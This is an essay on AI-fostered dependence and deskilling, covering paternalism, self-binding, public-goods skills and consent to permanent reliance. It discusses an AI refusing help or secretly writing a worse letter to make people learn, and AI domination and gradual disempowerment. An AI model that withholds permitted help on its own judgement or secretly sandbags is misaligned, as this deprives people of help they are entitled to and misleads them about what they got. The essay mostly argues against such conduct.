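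Nussbaum gives special weight to the preferences of people who have lived both ways. Women who learn to read, or to stand up to violence, don't want to go back. But people who get central heating don't usually want to go back to chopping wood either, so this evidence could favour the AI as easily as the farm. She answers by distinguishing giving up an activity from giving up the option of doing it. She describes a Muslim woman in Pakistan who regretted having stopped wearing the veil but fiercely opposed making it compulsory. Ruth could likewise skip farming lessons and still want the valley to offer them. It would be more worrying if she wanted to close the last farm school.

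### Would anyone choose to move there?

Even if most outsiders refused to live in the valley, that might not count against it, because they have adapted to their own lives just as Ruth has to hers. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable power, 60.2% preferred what they had and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the group with unreliable power, 58.3% preferred what they had and 5.8% chose the reliable service. Ruth and the visitor could likewise each prefer the life they are used to, without either having noticed anything about whose life is better.

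Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. Someone who thinks it would be bad to increase a quantity should ask whether it would be good to reduce it. If both changes seem bad, they have to explain why the present amount happens to be about right, since most amounts could be improved by moving one way or the other. The visitor thinks people would be worse off if they did much less for themselves. If he doesn't also think they would be better off doing much more, such as grinding their own flour and sewing their own clothes, he may just prefer what he is used to.

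He might still have a good explanation. Perhaps people have already handed over the worst drudgery, and handing over more would save little trouble but take away abilities they care about. He could also decide that people already do too little for themselves, in which case he passes the test. Bostrom and Ord add that the test is less decisive for very large changes, and complete AI care would be one.

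Their second version, the *double reversal test*, is more revealing here. Suppose people do 30 hours of housework and farming a week, and a crop disease adds another ten. An AI does the extra ten hours, so people still work 30. Years later the disease disappears and, with the AI still helping, people work only 20 hours. Few would ask the AI to stop so that they could go back to 30. This suggests that the AI's help would have been good even without the disease.

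Suppose that a virus weakens everyone's memory and a teaching programme makes up for the loss. When the virus dies out, people are more capable than they were before it. Few would want to make them forget what they learned, which suggests that the teaching was good in itself. Together, the two cases suggest that people would like less unavoidable work and more ability. But Ruth was spared the work and so never gained the abilities, and the test can't determine how much ability is worth giving up to avoid the work.

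### Approval after careful thought

Reflective endorsement is the approval a person would give after informed and unhurried thought. Colburn doesn't require people to have done this thinking. An unreflective cancer researcher can be living by her own values if she would approve of her work on reflection, and the same may be true of Ruth.

Brandt suggested that such thinking might involve going over the relevant facts repeatedly, without rewards, punishments or pressure from anyone important. Nussbaum approves of these conditions but denies that they are neutral, because they already assume that people should be independent and free from intimidation. Ruth could spend a year outside the valley, meet farmers and surgeons who love their work, and hear the best arguments against her way of life. She would also need to know that she could disagree with the AI without losing anything. If she then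 came home and still wanted nothing else, the visitor would have little reason to doubt her.

### When the carer brings up the judges

Nussbaum worries that any political system could justify itself by pointing to desires it had created. She quotes John Stuart Mill, who thought men had used women's whole education to make each woman "not a forced slave but a willing one". The AI in the valley has no such purpose, but it has helped raise everyone whose approval it might cite.

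This weakens every way of examining Ruth's answer. The AI keeps the records of her childhood, so anyone investigating how her preferences arose would have to ask it. The AI might have been entirely open about its methods and still have chosen, from a thousand possible upbringings, the one most likely to make her content. It would probably also make the films about life elsewhere and run the practice farm. Even an honest AI would have to decide whether to show her the harvest or the blisters first.

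People from outside can help only while some people still live outside the AI's care. If the AI looked after the whole world, within a lifetime nobody would remember living any other way. Careful thought would become less reliable too, because Ruth would be thinking in ways the AI had taught her. She might sincerely approve of her obedience, like the wife who wishes she didn't hate the dishes.

Parents also shape the children who later judge them, yet people still think it's possible to assess one's own upbringing. But children meet other families, and parents disagree with one another about a great deal and rarely produce exactly the adult they had in mind. A single AI that was much better at shaping people would remove most of these accidental checks. Ruth's approval would mean more if several independent AIs had brought up people in different valleys, and if some of those people had moved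 from one valley to another.

The visitor could learn more from complaints than from contented answers. Suppose 95% of people in the valley would say they were content if its way of life suited them, and 90% would still say so if it didn't, because of how they grew up. A visitor who began by thinking both equally likely would be about 51% sure that the valley suited people after one contented answer, but only 33% sure after one complaint. Some people complain wherever they live, so a few unhappy residents wouldn't prove that anything was wrong. But a neighbour's wish to leave is stronger evidence than Ruth's contentment, because their upbringing makes contentment the expected answer.

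## Whether an AI may withhold help to keep people capable

If Ruth turned down every cooking lesson, the AI could still get her to cook by refusing to make dinner. She might learn within a few weeks and even come to like cooking. Many people would still feel that the AI had no right to do this.

An AI could also do less for people in other ways. Suppose a tenant asks an AI to write to her landlord about a broken boiler. The AI could write the letter and offer to explain how she might write the next one herself. It could start with hints and write the letter only if she says she'd prefer that. It could refuse to write the letter and tell her that she ought to learn. Or it could write a bad letter while pretending to do its best, so that she stops relying on it. Any of these might make her a better letter writer, but they treat her very differently.

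| What the AI does | Can she get a good letter from it? | Does she know what it is doing? |
|---|---|---|
| Offers instruction with the letter | Yes | Yes |
| Gives hints unless she opts out | Yes, once she says so | Yes, if it tells her about the setting |
| Openly refuses | No | Yes |
| Secretly writes a worse letter | No | No |

### Mill on freedom and on aid

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. The adult's own good is "not a sufficient warrant". Other people may advise him, argue with him or beg him, but they may not compel him.

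One of Mill's reasons was that people usually know their own lives best and care most about them. This reason is weaker against a caring AI, which might understand the tenant's situation better than she does. Mill also thought that people develop judgement by using it, as they develop muscles. An AI that overruled every poor choice would leave people with no practice at choosing, however good its own choices were.

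Mill was wary of too much help. He imagined machines in human form that could build houses, grow corn and try legal cases, and thought it would be a considerable loss to replace even the imperfect people of his day with them. He also wanted citizens to do some things that officials could do better, such as serving on juries and running local government, because the work educated them.

John Stuart Mill proposed a test for charity and poor relief in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). Help has good effects, but relying on it often has bad ones. Aid passes the test if it gives people a better hope of succeeding by their own efforts, and fails if it replaces their own "labour, skill, and prudence". Suppose a man has so many debts that he has stopped opening his post. An AI would pass if it persuaded his creditors to wait and worked out a budget with him, but would fail if it quietly paid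 all his bills for ever.

Mill thought too little help could also do harm, because people who have no hope of succeeding are even less likely to make an effort than people who are sure of succeeding without it. He also wanted the law to guarantee subsistence to destitute people who were able to work, so he wouldn't have let anyone go hungry to teach them self-reliance.

Mill's test is too strict for everyday tasks, since a washing machine replaces its owner's labour and skill without harming her. It fits best when the help is largely meant to support a person's own effort. Even then, it describes good help but doesn't show that a helper may refuse someone who wants the work done for them.

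### Whose judgement counts

Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), distinguished soft from hard paternalism and accepted only the soft kind. Soft paternalism stops people from harming themselves only when their choice isn't voluntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. Mill's example was a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Hard paternalism would stop him even if he knew the bridge was unsafe and wanted to cross anyway.

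Gradual deskilling resembles the unsafe bridge in that the tenant chose to have the AI write each letter but may never have chosen to become unable to write letters herself. A soft paternalist would let the AI tell her that it has written her last two hundred letters and ask whether she minds. If she says she doesn't, her dependence is much closer to a choice, and Feinberg's argument gives the AI no further reason to withhold help.

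Feinberg was writing about criminal law, which forces people to do things. An AI that won't write a letter doesn't force anyone, but it can still be paternalistic by the definition Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher of law, gave in a 2000 article. On her account, paternalism is substituting one's own judgement for another person's, by action or omission, on a matter that is properly hers to decide, because one thinks one's own judgement is better.

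Suppose a man asks a friend to help him put up shelves. If she refuses because she thinks he asks for help too often and should learn, she insults him by putting her view of how he should live ahead of his own. Refusing because her back hurts would also leave him without help, but it wouldn't be insulting, because it involves no judgment of him. An AI has no injuries or other plans, so it has fewer innocent reasons to refuse than a friend does.

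An AI may have reasons to withhold help other than keeping people capable. Shiffrin argued that a court can decline to enforce a grossly unfair contract to avoid assisting in exploitation, without doubting anyone's ability to look after themselves. Similarly, if a student planned to pass off an essay as his own, an AI could decline to write it to avoid helping him deceive his teacher. The student might learn more as a result, but that wouldn't be the AI's reason for declining.

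### Offers, settings, refusals and secrets

On Shiffrin's account, there is little wrong with offering to teach the tenant as well as giving her the letter. She gets what she asked for and decides for herself whether to learn. The offer could become insulting if the AI repeated it with every letter, as though her first answer didn't count.

Making hints the default is harder to judge. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the word "nudge", point out that somebody has to choose a default and that people can still reject it. But defaults strongly affect what people do. In a 2001 study, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that 86% of new employees joined their company's pension plan when enrolled automatically, compared with 49% when they had to sign up. Many of these employees had probably not thought much about pensions, so a default can produce a result that people didn't deliberately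 choose.

Giving the answer first is also a default, and users may become dependent on it without choosing to. Since no default is neutral, it seems reasonable to pick the one most users would want if they thought about it, and to tell them what it is. That would probably be hints in a language-learning app and the finished return in a tax-filing app.

The opt-out also has to be easy. If someone makes 40 requests a day and has to spend 30 seconds getting past the hints each time, that takes her 20 minutes a day, or about 120 hours a year. Switching the hints off once in a setting would take her 30 seconds.

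An open refusal for the tenant's own good is paternalistic by Shiffrin's definition, but it is at least honest. She can argue with the AI, ask someone else or write the letter herself.

Secretly giving worse help takes away these options because she doesn't know she needs them. She may send the bad letter and spend the winter without heating. It also teaches poorly, because people who don't notice a fault have no reason to practise, and most students in the calculator experiments didn't notice when their calculator added 15% to the answer. People who do notice may stop trusting the AI about anything, including their medicine.

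### When nobody else can help

Declining to help usually leaves a person no worse off than if the helper had never existed. A tenant who can ask a friend, a law centre or another company's AI instead loses a few minutes. But Ruth's neighbours can't cook either and the AI grows all the food, so if it stops making dinner, it is using hunger to make her learn.

Similarly, English common law long ago required innkeepers to take in travellers if they had room and the traveller could pay, although most businesses could turn customers away. A traveller who arrived at night might have nowhere else to sleep, so an innkeeper's refusal could put him in danger.

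An AI that is the only source of help has the same kind of power. If it agreed to remove a man's appendix only after he had taken a course in first aid, he would have to obey, even if the course was useful and the AI had never used force against him. The AI's power depends on how badly he needs the help and how soon he could manage without it. It could refuse to solve crosswords without controlling anybody, even if it were the only source of that help.

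The AI's past actions matter too. If there are no surgeons because the AI replaced them, the man is not where he would have been without it. He gave up other sources of help partly because the AI was dependable. At a minimum, the AI would owe people like him long notice and a way to learn before it withdrew anything they needed. In Richard Schulz's study, some of the residents who had gained most from regular visits seemed to decline sharply after the visits stopped.

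If one AI refuses to help a tenant and other companies offer equally good ones, she will use another and learn nothing. An AI with no rivals could make her learn by refusing, but its refusal would be much closer to a command and so would tend to be harder to justify.

### Binding oneself in advance

People sometimes ask others to refuse them. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. When he begs, they follow his earlier order, and few people would say they insult him by doing so.

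Such arrangements can work in ordinary life. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose contents they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% accepted. But smokers offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who weren't, and the difference remained in a surprise test after a year. If people felt the same way about learning, few would ask an AI to hold back, but some of those who did would benefit.

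An AI that refused an answer under such an arrangement would be choosing between two of the user's judgements, not putting its own above them. But the user's earlier judgement isn't always the better one. A woman who told the AI in January to make her write her own reports may have a sick father by March and want the AI to write them. Odysseus knew in advance that the Sirens' song would distort his judgement, whereas hers in March may be sound, and better informed than it was in January.

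A delay handles much of this difficulty. In January, she could tell the AI to wait 24 hours before dropping the rule if she later asks it to. That would keep her from getting out of the rule just because she was tired at eleven at night, while still letting her end it if she had really changed her mind. She could also list exceptions, such as illness or work that affects other people's safety.

Self-binding justifies withholding help only from people who asked the AI to do so. The AI can't assume that Ruth would have bound herself if somebody had suggested it, because it would then be relying on its own judgement again.

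### Skills that everyone wants somebody to keep

An AI might also withhold help for the sake of other people. Some skills are what economists call *public goods*, meaning that one person's use of them leaves no less for others and nobody can easily keep others from benefiting. For example, a town in which many people know first aid is safer for everyone, including those who never learned any.

Suppose 10,000 people live in the town. Keeping up the skill takes each person $100 worth of time a year, and each person who does so gives every resident, herself included, 2 cents' worth of protection. Her practice is worth $200 to the town, but only 2 cents of that goes to her, so she does better by skipping it. If everybody skips it, though, nobody has any protection, while if everybody practises, each person gets $200 worth of protection for $100 worth of time. Russell's argument about enfeeblement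 relies on choices of this kind.

In a similar case, Mill supposed that factory workers could earn nearly as much in nine hours a day as in ten if they all stopped at nine. Each would be tempted to work a tenth hour for extra pay, and any agreement to stop at nine would collapse. A law limiting everyone to nine hours would carry out the workers' judgement of their own interests rather than overrule it, since they couldn't carry it out separately.

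In the same way, Ruth's valley could vote to have the AI leave roof repairs to people. The AI would then decline to mend her roof because of a public decision, even if she had voted against it. She could complain about being outvoted, as taxpayers do, but the AI wouldn't be telling her how to live. If the rule were published, she could also plan around it, which is what Yudkowsky likes about stable rules.

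The argument depends on people wanting the skill kept. If the AI merely inferred this and acted on it, it would be substituting its judgement for a whole population's. For most skills, each additional person who learns also adds less. The first fifty people who can mend a roof matter far more to the valley than the last fifty, and once enough people can do it, making Ruth learn adds almost nothing. The valley could usually get its fifty by paying volunteers, without refusing help to anyone.

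### What companies tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written rules relevant to this question. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the character and behaviour Anthropic wants from its model, Claude, in *Claude's Constitution*. They tell Claude not to encourage reliance on itself when this isn't in a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if it is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is bad for them.

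The same document warns repeatedly against paternalism. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them, and they think needless unhelpfulness has real downsides and isn't a safe choice. They also count supporting a person's growth as a sign of real care. Claude may decline a request, but it shouldn't give a deliberately weakened answer, such as the secretly bad letter, and present it as its best.

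Anthropic published this version of *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026 and expects to revise it. In late November, the preface on its website was still almost the same.

OpenAI revised its rulebook, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover. One of the five values in the new version is human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This could favour teaching the tenant to write her letter, since she would then be better able to act, or writing it for her, since that is what she chose.

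The Model Spec deals with part of this conflict. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs and risks paternalism. This is very close to Shiffrin's definition of paternalism. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model can point out that he might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what he would eventually decide as a decision he has already made.

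Both companies refer to what people would think on reflection. Under Anthropic's standard, Claude has to predict which kinds of reliance a person would approve of, while under OpenAI's passage, the model should help the person reflect and then accept the result. OpenAI's approach is safer if the model is too sure of itself, but it interrupts people more, and hardly anyone wants to reflect on every request for code.

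Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, complains that many of the Model Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Anthropic says much the same about Claude. These documents are good evidence of what the companies want, but weaker evidence of how their models behave.

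### Code, homework and surgery

A shopkeeper asks an AI for a short program that merges two price lists. She has never programmed and doesn't want to. The AI should write it under either company's rules. It could add a sentence about what to do if a supplier changes the format of its list, because she presumably wants the program to keep working. If she were a trainee programmer, having the AI write the program might make her learn less, since the programmers who left most of the work to AI in Shen and Tamkin's study learned the least. The AI can ask which she is, or mention the risk once, but it has no good reason to refuse in either case.

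A student tells an AI on Monday that he wants to learn calculus properly and asks it to give him only hints. On Thursday night, he demands the full solution to a problem. His earlier request justifies starting with hints and reminding him of what he said. If he still wants the solution, the AI should probably give it to him, because he didn't ask it to hold him to his goal. If he had told it to refuse until the next morning, however much he complained, it could fairly do so.

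His age matters as well. Mill excluded children from his principle, and OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets separate rules for users aged 13 to 17 because their developmental needs differ from those of adults. A school could reasonably lock an AI into giving only hints on a fifteen-year-old's homework, just as it makes him attend lessons. Anthropic's rules allow a business that builds on Claude to restrict what its users can change, so a tutoring company could do this too.

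Surgery is the hardest case. Suppose an AI operates more safely than any person, every patient sensibly chooses it, and within thirty years nobody else can do the work. Withholding the AI from some patients would keep human surgeons in practice, but those patients would complain that someone had used them for other people's benefit. The policy wouldn't be paternalistic, because it wouldn't be for those patients' own good.

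An example with invented numbers illustrates how large that sacrifice might be. Suppose a country wants 200 human surgeons, who each need 50 simple operations a year to stay in practice. If one patient in 10,000 dies when the AI operates and two in 10,000 die when a person does, those 10,000 operations cause one extra death a year on average. Suppose also that these surgeons would save 5,000 lives if the AI failed for a long time. On average, keeping them in practice would save more lives than it loses if the yearly chance of such a failure was above 1 in 5,000. If the chance was 1 in 100, the surgeons would save an average of 50 lives a year.

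Even if the benefits outweigh the harms overall, the AI isn't entitled to choose who takes the risk. If too few patients volunteered for human surgeons, the public could vote to reserve some minor operations for them, with exceptions for people at unusual risk. The AI would then openly decline those operations, under a rule that voters could repeal. It shouldn't invent such a rule itself, and it shouldn't turn away an emergency patient who has nobody else to ask.

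The philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold described a wider form of this problem in *Living with artificial intelligence* (2018). A powerful AI that does whatever its owner wants is dangerous if the owner wants something terrible. Safety may therefore require machines with their own ethical standards, but such machines could also limit everyone else's freedom. In Price and Vold's example, an AI might share out resources in Britain's National Health Service more efficiently but would take control away from senior doctors.

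Mill's principle suggests that the AI may refuse to help a poisoner but may not refuse Ruth her dinner. But an AI able to refuse the poisoner could also refuse Ruth. Price and Vold worried that machines might restrict people so skilfully that nobody noticed. Patients would notice such restrictions more easily if the hospital published a list of the operations its AI declined, with the reason for each and the date of the next vote.

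## Whether humanity can consent to permanent dependence

Voters who reserve some operations for human surgeons can change the rule at the next election. Suppose instead that the choice were permanent. A caring AI offers to run the world's farms, hospitals, power stations and courts, and honestly explains that within two generations nobody will be able to take the work back. Every adult on Earth gets a vote, and nine in ten say yes. If consent can justify permanent dependence, this vote looks like the best example.

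### Testing the vote

A woman who agrees to a hip replacement gives valid consent if she knows what the operation involves, has a real chance to refuse, and is deciding about her own body. It is doubtful whether a vote for permanent dependence on AI would meet any of these conditions.

Voters deciding whether to depend permanently on AI would know less than a patient consenting to surgery. A surgeon can describe thousands of earlier patients, but no society has ever lived in complete dependence on AI. Voters might not understand the AI's reasons either. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) distinguishes opacity, when people lack the tools to inspect an AI's reasoning, from incomprehensibility, when they could inspect all of it and still not follow it. Better tools would fix only opacity. People could instead judge the AI by its results, as patients judge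 doctors, and Rost thinks this is the most promising way for such an AI to earn legitimate authority. But they would need to know how things would have gone without the AI, and a very capable AI could influence the measures they used to judge it.

Consent also requires that people can bear the consequences of refusing. They couldn't if the AI were the only source of medicine and treated only people who accepted the whole arrangement. The choice would be freer if the AI shared its medicines regardless of how people voted.

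The voters may also not be entitled to decide for everyone. The world has nearly six billion adults, so a minority of one in ten would be almost 600 million people. Majorities often bind minorities, for example by raising taxes, but this is fair partly because the losers can try to win the next vote. They couldn't do that if the decision were permanent. The AI could leave dissenters some regions with their own farms and hospitals, but people not yet born can't ask for the same arrangement.

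### The contract of slavery

Mill thought some agreements should have no force even when a person makes them knowingly and about his own life. His example in *On Liberty* is a man who sells himself into slavery. Mill held that other people should normally respect a man's choices, because choosing something is evidence that it suits him, or that he can at least bear it. But once the man is a slave, his staying is no longer evidence that slavery suits him, because he can't leave. He has also used his freedom to give it up. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom can't require that he "should be free not to be free".

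The point about evidence applies to dependence even when nobody is enslaved. If the people in Ruth's valley would starve without their AI, their keeping it is weak evidence that they are better off with it.

One objection is that people make irrevocable choices all the time. A woman can give her brother a kidney or have a child, and few people would stop her just because she can't undo it. Nozick even thought a free society would let people sell themselves into slavery. Mill admitted that the "necessities of life" continually require people to accept some limits on their freedom.

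Permanent dependence on an AI could resemble either donating a kidney or agreeing to become a slave. A kidney donor gives up one organ and goes on making her own decisions, while someone who agrees to slavery hands over all his later decisions at once. People who depended on an AI would be more like the donor if they could still direct or replace it, and more like the slave if they couldn't direct, replace or refuse it, however well it treated them.

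Mill also thought that people should perhaps have some freedom to withdraw from any contract except those about money. But he added that withdrawing can wrong those who have come to rely on the arrangement, and his main example was the children of a marriage. Similarly, a town that dismissed its AI might leave its sick without a doctor. People who want the right to withdraw therefore also need a plan for neighbours who couldn't cope with the change.

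### Deciding for later generations

Even if people may give away their own freedom, it doesn't follow that they may give away their grandchildren's. In his 1784 essay *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?*, Kant asked whether a group of clergymen could swear to keep one set of doctrines for ever. He answered that such a contract would be void even if the highest authorities ratified it, because one age may not make it impossible for the next to correct and extend its knowledge. He thought a people could accept fixed arrangements for a specified short period, provided everyone remained free to criticise them in print. A person could also put off thinking for himself for a while, but had no right to give it up for good, and still less to do so on behalf of later generations.

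Kant thought people often liked being immature, meaning unable to use their own understanding without guidance. They could pay a doctor to judge their diet and a spiritual adviser to be their conscience. Their guardians then frightened them with the dangers of walking alone, although they would have learned to walk after a few falls. A caring AI wouldn't exaggerate the dangers, but after a century of dependence, the real dangers might be enough to discourage people from trying. The first person to attempt surgery again, for example, would put the patient at risk.

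This argument applies more clearly to thinking than to practical skill. Parents who left their children unable to plough, but able to question everything the AI did, might not have broken Kant's rule. His remedy is also weaker against dependence than against an oath. He thought later generations could simply dismiss such an agreement, but dismissing it wouldn't give them the skills they lacked, such as how to run a hospital.

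In a passage that Ellerman quotes, Kant objects to paternal government because the ruler decides what should make people happy, and they can only hope he is kind enough to want it for them. A kinder ruler would give them better things, but they would have no more say in what happiness is. Kant's objection applies to an AI that decides what a good life is for people, and much less to one that carries out their own plans.

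In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a 1789 letter, Jefferson calculated how long one generation may bind another. He wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it during their lives but may not leave it burdened with their debts. According to his mortality table, half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years and argued that every public debt, law and constitution should expire after that time, because most of the people who could have agreed to it would be gone.

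Jefferson argued that being able to repeal a law isn't equivalent to having it expire. Factions, bribery and unequal representation get in the way of repeal, so he thought a law that expires is easier to manage. By the same reasoning, an AI's authority should end on a fixed date unless people renew it. People can often live without an expired law, but if only the AI could run their water supply, they would have to renew its authority every time.

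Madison replied that the dead leave improvements as well as debts, and that some debts benefit the unborn, such as those taken on to drive off an invader. This is a good point in favour of a caring AI, which might leave later generations a world without malaria or poverty, and they would probably be grateful. But leaving them these benefits does not usually require leaving them dependent, because a generation that can pass on a cure for malaria can usually pass on a medical school too.

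People can't avoid making some permanent decisions for the unborn. Nobody alive today agreed that humanity should take up farming, and eight billion people couldn't now go back to hunting and gathering. Irreversible dependence therefore isn't wrong merely because later generations never consented to it. But farming left people doing the work, so later generations could change what they grew and argue about who owned the land. Someone born into complete dependence on AI would inherit an arrangement they hadn't chosen and lacked the skills to change.

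*On Liberty* gives her a claim to some of those skills. Mill wrote that a person should be free in his own concerns but not "in acting for another", and he had parents especially in mind. He wanted yearly public examinations to make sure children learned and remembered a minimum of general knowledge. He also wanted many competing kinds of education, because he feared a single system run by the state would make everyone alike. An AI that taught every child would be an even more powerful system of this kind.

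The girl may have no complaint about the original vote, because if it had gone the other way, different people would have met and had different children, and she would never have existed. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Even if it excuses the voters, it doesn't excuse the AI for what it does after she is born, because she would be the same girl whether or not someone taught her medicine.

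### A kind master

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said of future computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people shouldn't want to be pets even if they are lucky. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, under which a master dominates a slave if he can interfere in the slave's choices as he pleases, even if he never does. *Digital Domination* (2025) describes how such a master can control the slave without interfering, because the slave works out what the master wants and does it to avoid trouble.

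Sparrow considers the reply that a friendly AI would interfere only for people's own good. He answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and that power is compatible with freedom only if people can challenge it and, in the end, stop it. He finds more merit in the suggestion that people could make the decisions while the AI carried them out. But a superintelligent AI could presumably ignore their decisions, so they would still depend on its goodwill.

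Sparrow thinks the AI would have to be unable to harm people, even if it were guaranteed never to want to. Its design might, for example, make it impossible for it to want to harm them. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Making its motives permanent would also be risky, because if it had misunderstood people's interests, it would go on misunderstanding them.

If Sparrow is right, consent doesn't solve the problem, because a slave who agreed to be a slave still has a master. Teaching people skills wouldn't solve it either, because even a town full of surgeons and farmers would be at the mercy of an AI that could overpower them. Sparrow concludes that researchers should reconsider building such an AI, so his argument gives one only an indirect reason to keep people competent.

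Pettit's standard may also be impossible to meet. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that a large enough group of citizens could always combine to interfere with any one person, so nobody is ever free in this sense. Republicans can answer that the citizens would first have to organise, while a single powerful AI could act immediately. This difference makes the AI more worrying than a crowd, but it also suggests that domination comes in degrees and that people could reasonably accept a little of it in return for large benefits.

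Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes several ways people might be disempowered, including domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. People are dominated when someone else has illegitimate power over them, incapacitated when they can no longer build a flourishing life, and disenfranchised when humanity loses its influence over civilisation's direction. Having power over people doesn't always disempower them. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the players train and who plays where, with their consent and for their benefit. An AI with similar consent might have great power over people without dominating them. But the players can leave the team, and they know enough basketball to tell when the coaching is bad.

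Bales leaves open whether some disempowerment might be desirable, and notes that a cruel dictator losing control is different from a democracy losing it. He assumes that the AI doesn't care whether humans flourish, so many of his reasons for expecting incapacitation don't apply to a caring AI. Disenfranchisement could still happen, as in one of his scenarios, where humans keep control of most of the Earth and live well there while AI systems shape the rest of the galaxy.

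Some people would be content with that. In a discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, one commenter thinks it would be fine for humans to receive less than 1% of the world's income if they had a high standard of living and AI treated them well. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls humans selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and argues that it could be "a grave mistake" not to hand control to an AI that shared their aims. Even Sparrow allows that people might sometimes have good reason to become an AI's pets, though he sees this as a threat. These are reasonable arguments for handing over a great deal, but weaker ones for making the handover permanent, because people might be wrong about the AI.

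### Dependence that nobody chooses

Humanity may never vote on whether to depend on AI permanently. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence without any AI trying to seize power. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that let AI make faster decisions. Students and employers stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, so the skill can decline before AI is good at it. Governments have listened to citizens partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and they will have less reason to listen when AI does the work. As AI companies grow richer, they can press governments and the public to accept still more AI.

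Kulveit and colleagues think humanity's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible. A caring AI would presumably prevent their worst case, in which people struggle to get food and shelter in a rich economy. In a milder case, which they call relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, and this could easily look like success.

People might also approve many useful handovers of control to an AI, one at a time, without ever agreeing to a world in which nobody can reverse them. Rost describes legislatures that see an AI do well in one area and so give it another, while emergencies lead it to take on still more.

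*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that there is less reason to worry, because a slow process gives people time to notice it and respond with AI's help. It also argues that if AI systems are well aligned, the people who own companies or run governments will probably keep their power, so the likelier danger is that a few humans end up with too much. This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would gradually lose power. But people can't respond by taking work back if they have already lost the skills to do it. A caring AI could help by warning them before the last surgeons retired, for example, so that they could still decide whether to preserve those skills.

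### What it is worth to be able to leave

A simple calculation shows why the ability to leave matters. Suppose that dependence on an AI has an 80% chance of turning out well, which would be worth 100 compared with carrying on as before. Otherwise it turns out badly and is worth −300. If people commit themselves permanently, the average value is

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20.

This is better than refusing, which is worth 0. But suppose people could hold a trial that costs 10 and reveals how things will turn out. If the news is bad, they leave and go back to 0. The trial is worth

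0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 − 10 = 70.

Now suppose that people's skills decay during the trial, so that leaving costs 250 in hunger, accidents and years of retraining. They would still leave a bad arrangement, because losing 250 is better than losing 300, but the trial is now worth only

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 250 − 10 = 20.

| Choice | Result if dependence is good | Result if dependence is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
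| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Commit permanently | 100 | −300 | 20 |
| Hold a trial and keep the skills | 90 | −10 | 70 |
| Hold a trial and lose the skills | 90 | −260 | 20 |

If people lose the skills, the trial is no better than a permanent commitment, even though they are still legally free to leave. In this example, keeping the skills is worth 50. People also need enough judgement to recognise a bad arrangement. If they kept their skills but recognised a bad arrangement only half the time, the trial would be worth 40 instead of 70.

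Consent is therefore revocable in practice only if people stay competent enough to use their right to revoke it. Mill described the same problem in governments in *On Liberty*, where he wrote that the Russian Czar could send any official to Siberia but couldn't govern without the officials as a body. In other countries, a revolution might replace the ruler, but the bureaucracy carried on as before because nobody else could do its work. Rost similarly concludes that a formal power to override AI is not enough if people lack the practical capacity to do so. Not everyone needs this capacity. A society could rely on the trained minority who make up its recovery capacity, as long as the public could tell when to call on them.

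A trial also has to last long enough to reveal any harm. If dependence is bad for children who grow up with it, the harm might take forty years to show, and by then most people who remember how to do the work will have retired. The children may also have come to prefer the only life they know. To be able to go back, people would have to keep training replacements throughout the trial, or let some regions stay out of it.

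Waiting can do too much harm. With the skills intact, the trial is better than a permanent commitment only if its losses are below 60. About 60 million people die each year. If an AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, keeping it out of hospitals for ten years would mean 60 million preventable deaths. That is a strong reason to accept its help quickly, but a much weaker reason to give up the ability to stop relying on it, because hospitals can use the AI while some doctors keep their skills in use.

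A permanent commitment makes more sense if people are almost certain that dependence will be good. With these numbers, a trial that lowers the outcome's value by 10 is worthwhile until they are about 97% sure. A permanent commitment also makes sense if they have nothing tolerable to go back to. If a plague made life without the AI worth −400, for example, people would stay even in a bad arrangement worth −300, so a trial would gain them nothing.

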